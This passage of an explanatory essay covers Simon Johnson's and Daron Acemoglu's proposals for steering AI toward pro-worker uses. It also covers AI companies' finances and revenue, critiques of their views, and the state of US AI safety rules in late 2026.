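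The Fed also found that seven technology companies have more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets. Most of this is not hidden lending, though it resembles Hyperion on a much larger scale. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from company filings and found $1.14 trillion of leases that had not yet started and $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts. Guarantees for other companies came to $115 billion, or about 4% of the total, though Nvidia's Ohio guarantee would raise that to 7%. The total also includes payments due over decades, counted at face value.

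These commitments can still spread losses because developers and suppliers borrow against them. Fed Governor Michael Barr warned that investors may sell more heavily in a downturn if they cannot tell who holds the risk. Johnson and Novelli had already called the credit risks in supplier finance "murky".

AI companies' revenue has been the best news for investors. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. They put Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion by the end of July. In October OpenAI's figure turned out to be $50 billion, about $20 billion below earlier reports (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

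The two companies' combined revenue is about $115 billion, or 15% of the $750 billion that suppliers need in the illustration. Sales by other AI companies would add to this, and if the two companies' revenue doubled every year, it would pass $750 billion in less than three years. But some of their customers may be spending money that came from suppliers. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular financing makes real demand hard to judge.

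Revenue also measures only what customers pay, and there is less evidence about what they gain. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Somebody still has to check the extra code and turn it into a product, and users have to want it. A 30% increase in releases is large, but a company that produces software more cheaply without finding more users has mainly cut its costs, which is what the executives told Johnson and Novelli they expected to do.

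## What does Johnson want governments to do about AI companies?

Johnson does not expect companies to voluntarily stop using AI to cut staff, so he wants governments to change which uses of AI are profitable. He and his co-authors set out most of their proposals in 2023, including new taxes, rights over data, limits on surveillance and public money for research.

### "Big Tech Is Bad. Big A.I. Will Be Worse."

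In their June 2023 *New York Times* op-ed, Acemoglu and Johnson argued that Microsoft and Alphabet were gaining control of AI and that nobody was strong enough to restrain them. Microsoft was worth $2.4 trillion and Alphabet $1.6 trillion, and the op-ed described all their competitors as far behind.

Acemoglu and Johnson compare AI with 19th-century industry. Karl Marx expected a few owners to monopolise production, run the political system and keep workers poor. He was wrong, they write, because new firms kept disrupting old ones, workers gained unions and political representation, and governments learned to regulate. They fear he could be right about AI, because AI takes more money to build than a steel mill did, forty years of deregulation have weakened the unions, and they think the US government has become too weak to regulate large companies.

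They also worry about control over information, which they think has been a source of political power since the scribes of Mesopotamia. A chatbot gives one answer where people used to compare several sources. This complaint is weaker now that chatbots often link to their sources, though many people will not follow the links.

In their op-ed, Acemoglu and Johnson want Congress to give people ownership of the data that companies use to build AI, so that the companies have to offer something in return. They do not explain how people would bargain. One person's data is worth almost nothing to a company that trains on billions of pages, so owners would have little leverage unless they negotiated as a group. Acemoglu and Johnson also want regulation to protect privacy and limit how much employers and the police monitor people.

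The most original remedy is a graduated corporate tax, with higher rates for companies that make more profit in dollars. If the rate were 20% on the first $10 billion of profit and 40% on the rest, a company with $100 billion of profit would pay $38 billion. If it split into ten equal companies and total profit stayed the same, they would pay $20 billion in total. Shareholders would gain as long as the split reduced total profit by less than $22.5 billion, so they would have a reason to demand it. Splitting the company in two would save only $2 billion. If a company stayed whole, the government could spend the extra tax on education and other public goods.

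This tax would be based on a company's size rather than its market power. At the rates above, a grocery chain that earned $15 billion on thin margins would pay a higher share than a drug company that earned $1 billion from a monopoly. Even a powerful AI company would pay nothing if it lost money.

The op-ed was right that a few rich companies would dominate AI but wrong about which ones. OpenAI and Anthropic are now among the leaders, although Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and Google in Anthropic. It is unclear whether more competition would help workers. Acemoglu and Johnson hope it would bring more varied ideas, some of them better for workers, but rival developers might just sell the same automation more cheaply.

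### Surveillance and trade with China

In "Will Democracies Stand Up to Big Brother?", published the same month, Johnson and colleagues discuss monitoring. A supervisor can watch only a few people at a time. AI is good at finding patterns, so it can recognise faces and judge from people's movements whether they are behaving as they should. That makes it cheap to watch a whole workforce or city. Amazon requires delivery workers to use an app that scores their driving, and some drivers say it tracks them when they are off work. The consultancy Gartner estimated that 60% of large employers were tracking workers digitally, twice the share before the pandemic.

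Monitoring can raise output, but mainly by making people work harder. An employer with cheap monitoring may get the extra effort that Henry Ford got by raising wages, without having to pay workers more.

Johnson and colleagues want employers to disclose any AI they use to track or punish workers, and to explain how it reaches its recommendations. A worker fired on an AI's recommendation should be able to contest the decision. Contesting it is difficult when even the developers do not understand how the system works.

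They expect democracies to agree on standards like these because people on both the left and the right dislike being watched. They do not expect China to join, since its government uses surveillance to suppress dissent and exports the equipment to other countries. They therefore propose two forms of economic pressure.

One of Johnson's proposals is to limit patents on surveillance technology. Investors are reluctant to back a company whose invention anyone can copy, so less money would go into inventing new ways to watch people. But an existing invention is cheaper to use without a patent. Companies can keep software secret instead of patenting it, and a government that wants surveillance can pay for the research itself. The measure might slow American start-ups without much affecting Chinese suppliers.

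The other is to admit only products made in full compliance with surveillance safeguards. Johnson and colleagues argue that America and Europe opened their markets to China in the 1990s and early 2000s partly in the hope of making it more democratic, but that it became more authoritarian.

Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) extended this argument in December in a column that does not mention AI, which Project Syndicate lists as "Kissinger's Opening to China Will Haunt American Politics in 2024". They write that China's government never allowed the reforms that let British and American workers share in the gains from industry, and that the resulting flood of cheap exports helped eliminate more than two million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. They conclude that only countries with a strong commitment to human rights and political freedom should have unrestricted access to the American market.

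They call this the original vision of the 1944 Bretton Woods agreement. That is doubtful, because the Soviet Union sent a delegation to the conference and the agreement dealt with currencies and lending rather than access to markets.

In *America's Real China Problem*, a column from the previous month that Diplomatic Courier reprinted, Acemoglu and Johnson say that technology policy should be a key part of international economic relations. They argue that if America supports technology that favours capital over labour, its workers will lose from trade as they have for half a century, and that investing in pro-worker technology would give them a better chance of gaining.

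A trade rule on surveillance would be hard to enforce, because customs officers cannot tell from a product whether the workers who made it were monitored. America faced a similar problem with goods from Xinjiang, and its law presumes they were made with forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. A rule on surveillance could copy this, but democracies would first have to adopt the safeguards themselves, because they could hardly turn away foreign goods over monitoring that their own employers practise.

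### "Rebalancing AI"

The fullest list of policies is in *Rebalancing AI* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023), an article for the IMF's magazine. It starts by explaining why higher productivity need not lead to more hiring. Suppose ten packers in a warehouse ship 1,000 parcels a day. The owner installs robots, keeps two packers and ships 1,200. Output per worker has risen from 100 parcels to 600, but a third packer would add nothing, because the robots set the pace. Employers decide whether to hire by looking at what one more worker would add, which economists call marginal productivity. Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to favour technology that raises it, and they propose five policies.

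Johnson's most precise proposal is to tax labour and machines equally. In America and many other countries, a firm pays more tax when it hires someone than when it buys software to do the same job. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 before tax and the software costs $55,000. If the tax is 25% on labour and 5% on software, the worker costs $62,500 and the software $57,750, so the firm automates even though the software costs more before tax. With a tax of 15% on both, the worker costs $57,500 and the software $63,250, so the firm keeps the worker.

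This would discourage the "so-so" automation that Acemoglu and Johnson dislike most. It would not save a job that software can do for $20,000, and AI is becoming able to do more of these jobs. Equal taxes would also make training cheaper relative to software, which might encourage firms to give AI to their workers instead of replacing them.

Acemoglu and Johnson also want governments to change how AI companies earn money by taxing digital advertising, giving consumers ownership of their data, and encouraging or even requiring more competition. An advertising business profits from holding people's attention, so taxing it would make other products relatively more attractive. But the tax would not necessarily protect jobs, because a developer that gives up advertising may sell software to businesses instead, and many businesses will buy it to cut staff.

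Under "labor voice", the article calls for restrictions on untested AI in hiring, firing and monitoring. If employers cannot rely on surveillance to get more work out of people, they have more reason to invest in better tools and skills. But the restrictions would protect workers without giving them a say in what companies build. A policy memo from the same year is slightly more specific about the means. According to a summary by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, *AI needs to be more 'pro-worker.' These 5 policies can help*, the memo proposes that the federal workplace safety agency limit surveillance. On worker voice, they write only that finding ways to strengthen it could be helpful.

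The remaining two policies depend on each other. Governments would fund research into AI that works alongside human expertise, which private companies neglect, especially in fields such as education and health care. They would also develop their own AI expertise, so that officials could tell whether products marketed as helping teachers or nurses really do. Public schools and hospitals could then buy the ones that help, giving developers a market for something other than automation. In a 2026 paper for The Hamilton Project, Acemoglu, Johnson and Autor also propose antitrust enforcement and intellectual-property protection for workers' expertise, Dhaka Courier reports.

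### Spreading innovation around the country

Johnson makes a separate case for public investment in an August 2024 column, which the Gulf Times printed as *How to create more good jobs*. The column is about technology in general and does not mention AI. Johnson (2024) observes that innovation and good jobs have clustered in a few big cities, and he blames frustration elsewhere for self-destructive policies such as Brexit.

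Johnson argues that private investors put too little into basic science because much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and is worth $300 million to the country, but the company that pays for it can earn only $80 million from it. The company will turn it down, so the government should pay.

Johnson wants more money for science, more help in turning discoveries into products, and conditions that let people build companies where the inventions were made. His model is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which increased support for research and aimed to spread it around America. The government designated 31 technology hubs and in July 2024 announced $504 million for 12 of them.

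Johnson concedes that some of the 12 hubs may fail and that their funding is almost certainly too small to matter much. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft now invest the same amount about every five hours. He is encouraged that all but four states won at least a planning grant, though a sceptic might conclude that Washington was trying to please as many senators as possible.

Johnson is also less worried about competition in the 2024 column than in the 2023 op-ed, where he and Acemoglu warned that unrestricted arms races usually end badly. He now expects a race between countries to invent things to be good for jobs, as long as the inventions are useful. He lists digital advertising with tobacco and junk food as products that are not useful.

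In June 2025 Johnson again emphasised the danger, telling Bruce Edwards of the IMF's magazine that a "vision oligarchy", a handful of people who decide what AI should be, could steer it in a direction that undermines democracy. He compared the deference shown to them with the deference shown to bankers before 2008, and said some guardrails might be necessary.

### Can governments steer technology?

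Laurence Siegel of the CFA Institute Research Foundation thinks governments should not try to control technology. In "The Folly of Trying to Control Technology", his 2023 review of *Power and Progress* for Advisor Perspectives, he accepts that governments have successfully supported inventions such as antibiotics and the internet, but thinks they are much worse at holding technology back. He cites Sri Lanka, which crippled its farms by banning synthetic fertiliser in 2021, and Zambia, which made a famine worse in 2002 by refusing genetically modified food. He also argues that if one country restrains a promising technology, someone in another will develop it. He doubts that experts can foresee what needs restraining, since people were still arguing about how to restrain Google six months before he wrote, and then ChatGPT appeared.

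In "Rebalancing AI", Acemoglu and Johnson argue that redirecting technology "is not easy, but it is possible". Acemoglu cites renewable energy as an example, which governments supported until it became competitive. Gans explains that when businesses say they have no choice but to automate, the two economists point out that companies made different choices where labour had more power.

Siegel's examples are bans, and Johnson proposes few bans. A government can tax labour and software equally without predicting anything, because it would only stop favouring software. Siegel's doubts about foresight are a stronger objection to the plan to fund and buy pro-worker AI. Managers determine whether call-centre software replaces agents, so an official who inspects the product may not be able to tell what it will do. Officials would have to follow what happens to workers after a hospital or school adopts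 a product.

The argument resumed in August 2026, when The Economist published a long critique of Acemoglu. Johnson shares some of the views it attacked, though he was not its target. According to Dhaka Courier, which printed a Project Syndicate commentary defending Acemoglu, The Economist said that Acemoglu's pessimism about AI and his preference for steering the technology rest on dubious assumptions and underestimate its economic benefits. The Economist also criticized *Power and Progress*, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique 'hit piece'*.

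The charge about benefits applies to Johnson too. In "Rebalancing AI" he and Acemoglu expected at most a modest rise in economic growth in the medium term. Acemoglu has since conceded that his own 2024 forecast of AI's effect on productivity did not account for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. More capable AI strengthens the case for government action because it puts more jobs at risk, but it also strengthens the case for caution because mistakenly blocking a useful product would do more harm.

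The Economist also called Acemoglu's approach unspecific. *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, defends him for taking the side of workers but also finds his proposals "all too vague". That criticism is fair for much of what he and Johnson have written for the press. The op-ed gives no rates for its graduated tax, and "Rebalancing AI" gives no figure for research funding.

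### American rules since the "minimal guardrails" remark

In December 2025 Johnson and Novelli wrote that American technology companies, fearing China, were scaling up AI "with minimal guardrails". California had passed a law on the most advanced AI, SB 53, but it had not yet taken effect. Four measures now matter most:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
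| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary for companies | The government can examine top models up to 30 days before release |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary, with six companies | Internal controls, independent audits and board oversight |

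The state laws are binding. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) puts New York's maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

The federal government has been more forceful than its voluntary order suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of one of its models at the government's request. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

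The accord is much softer. It creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has since added deadlines. The six companies have agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

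"Minimal guardrails" was therefore a fair description in 2025, but it now overstates the lack of safety rules, though it still fits policy on jobs. None of the four measures includes Johnson's graduated profit tax, his tax on digital advertising or equal taxation of labour and software. None gives people ownership of their data, limits how employers monitor workers, pays for research into pro-worker AI, or uses patent and trade policy against surveillance. California's whistleblower rules give some workers a voice, but they protect people who report dangers at AI companies, not clerks who lose their jobs to AI. Federal officials may learn more about AI from early access to models, though the British institute that Johnson chairs is closer to the expertise he had in mind.

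US tax policy has moved away from Johnson's proposal. In July 2025 Congress permanently restored a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. That reduced the tax on investing in machines, while employers still pay payroll tax on everyone they hire.
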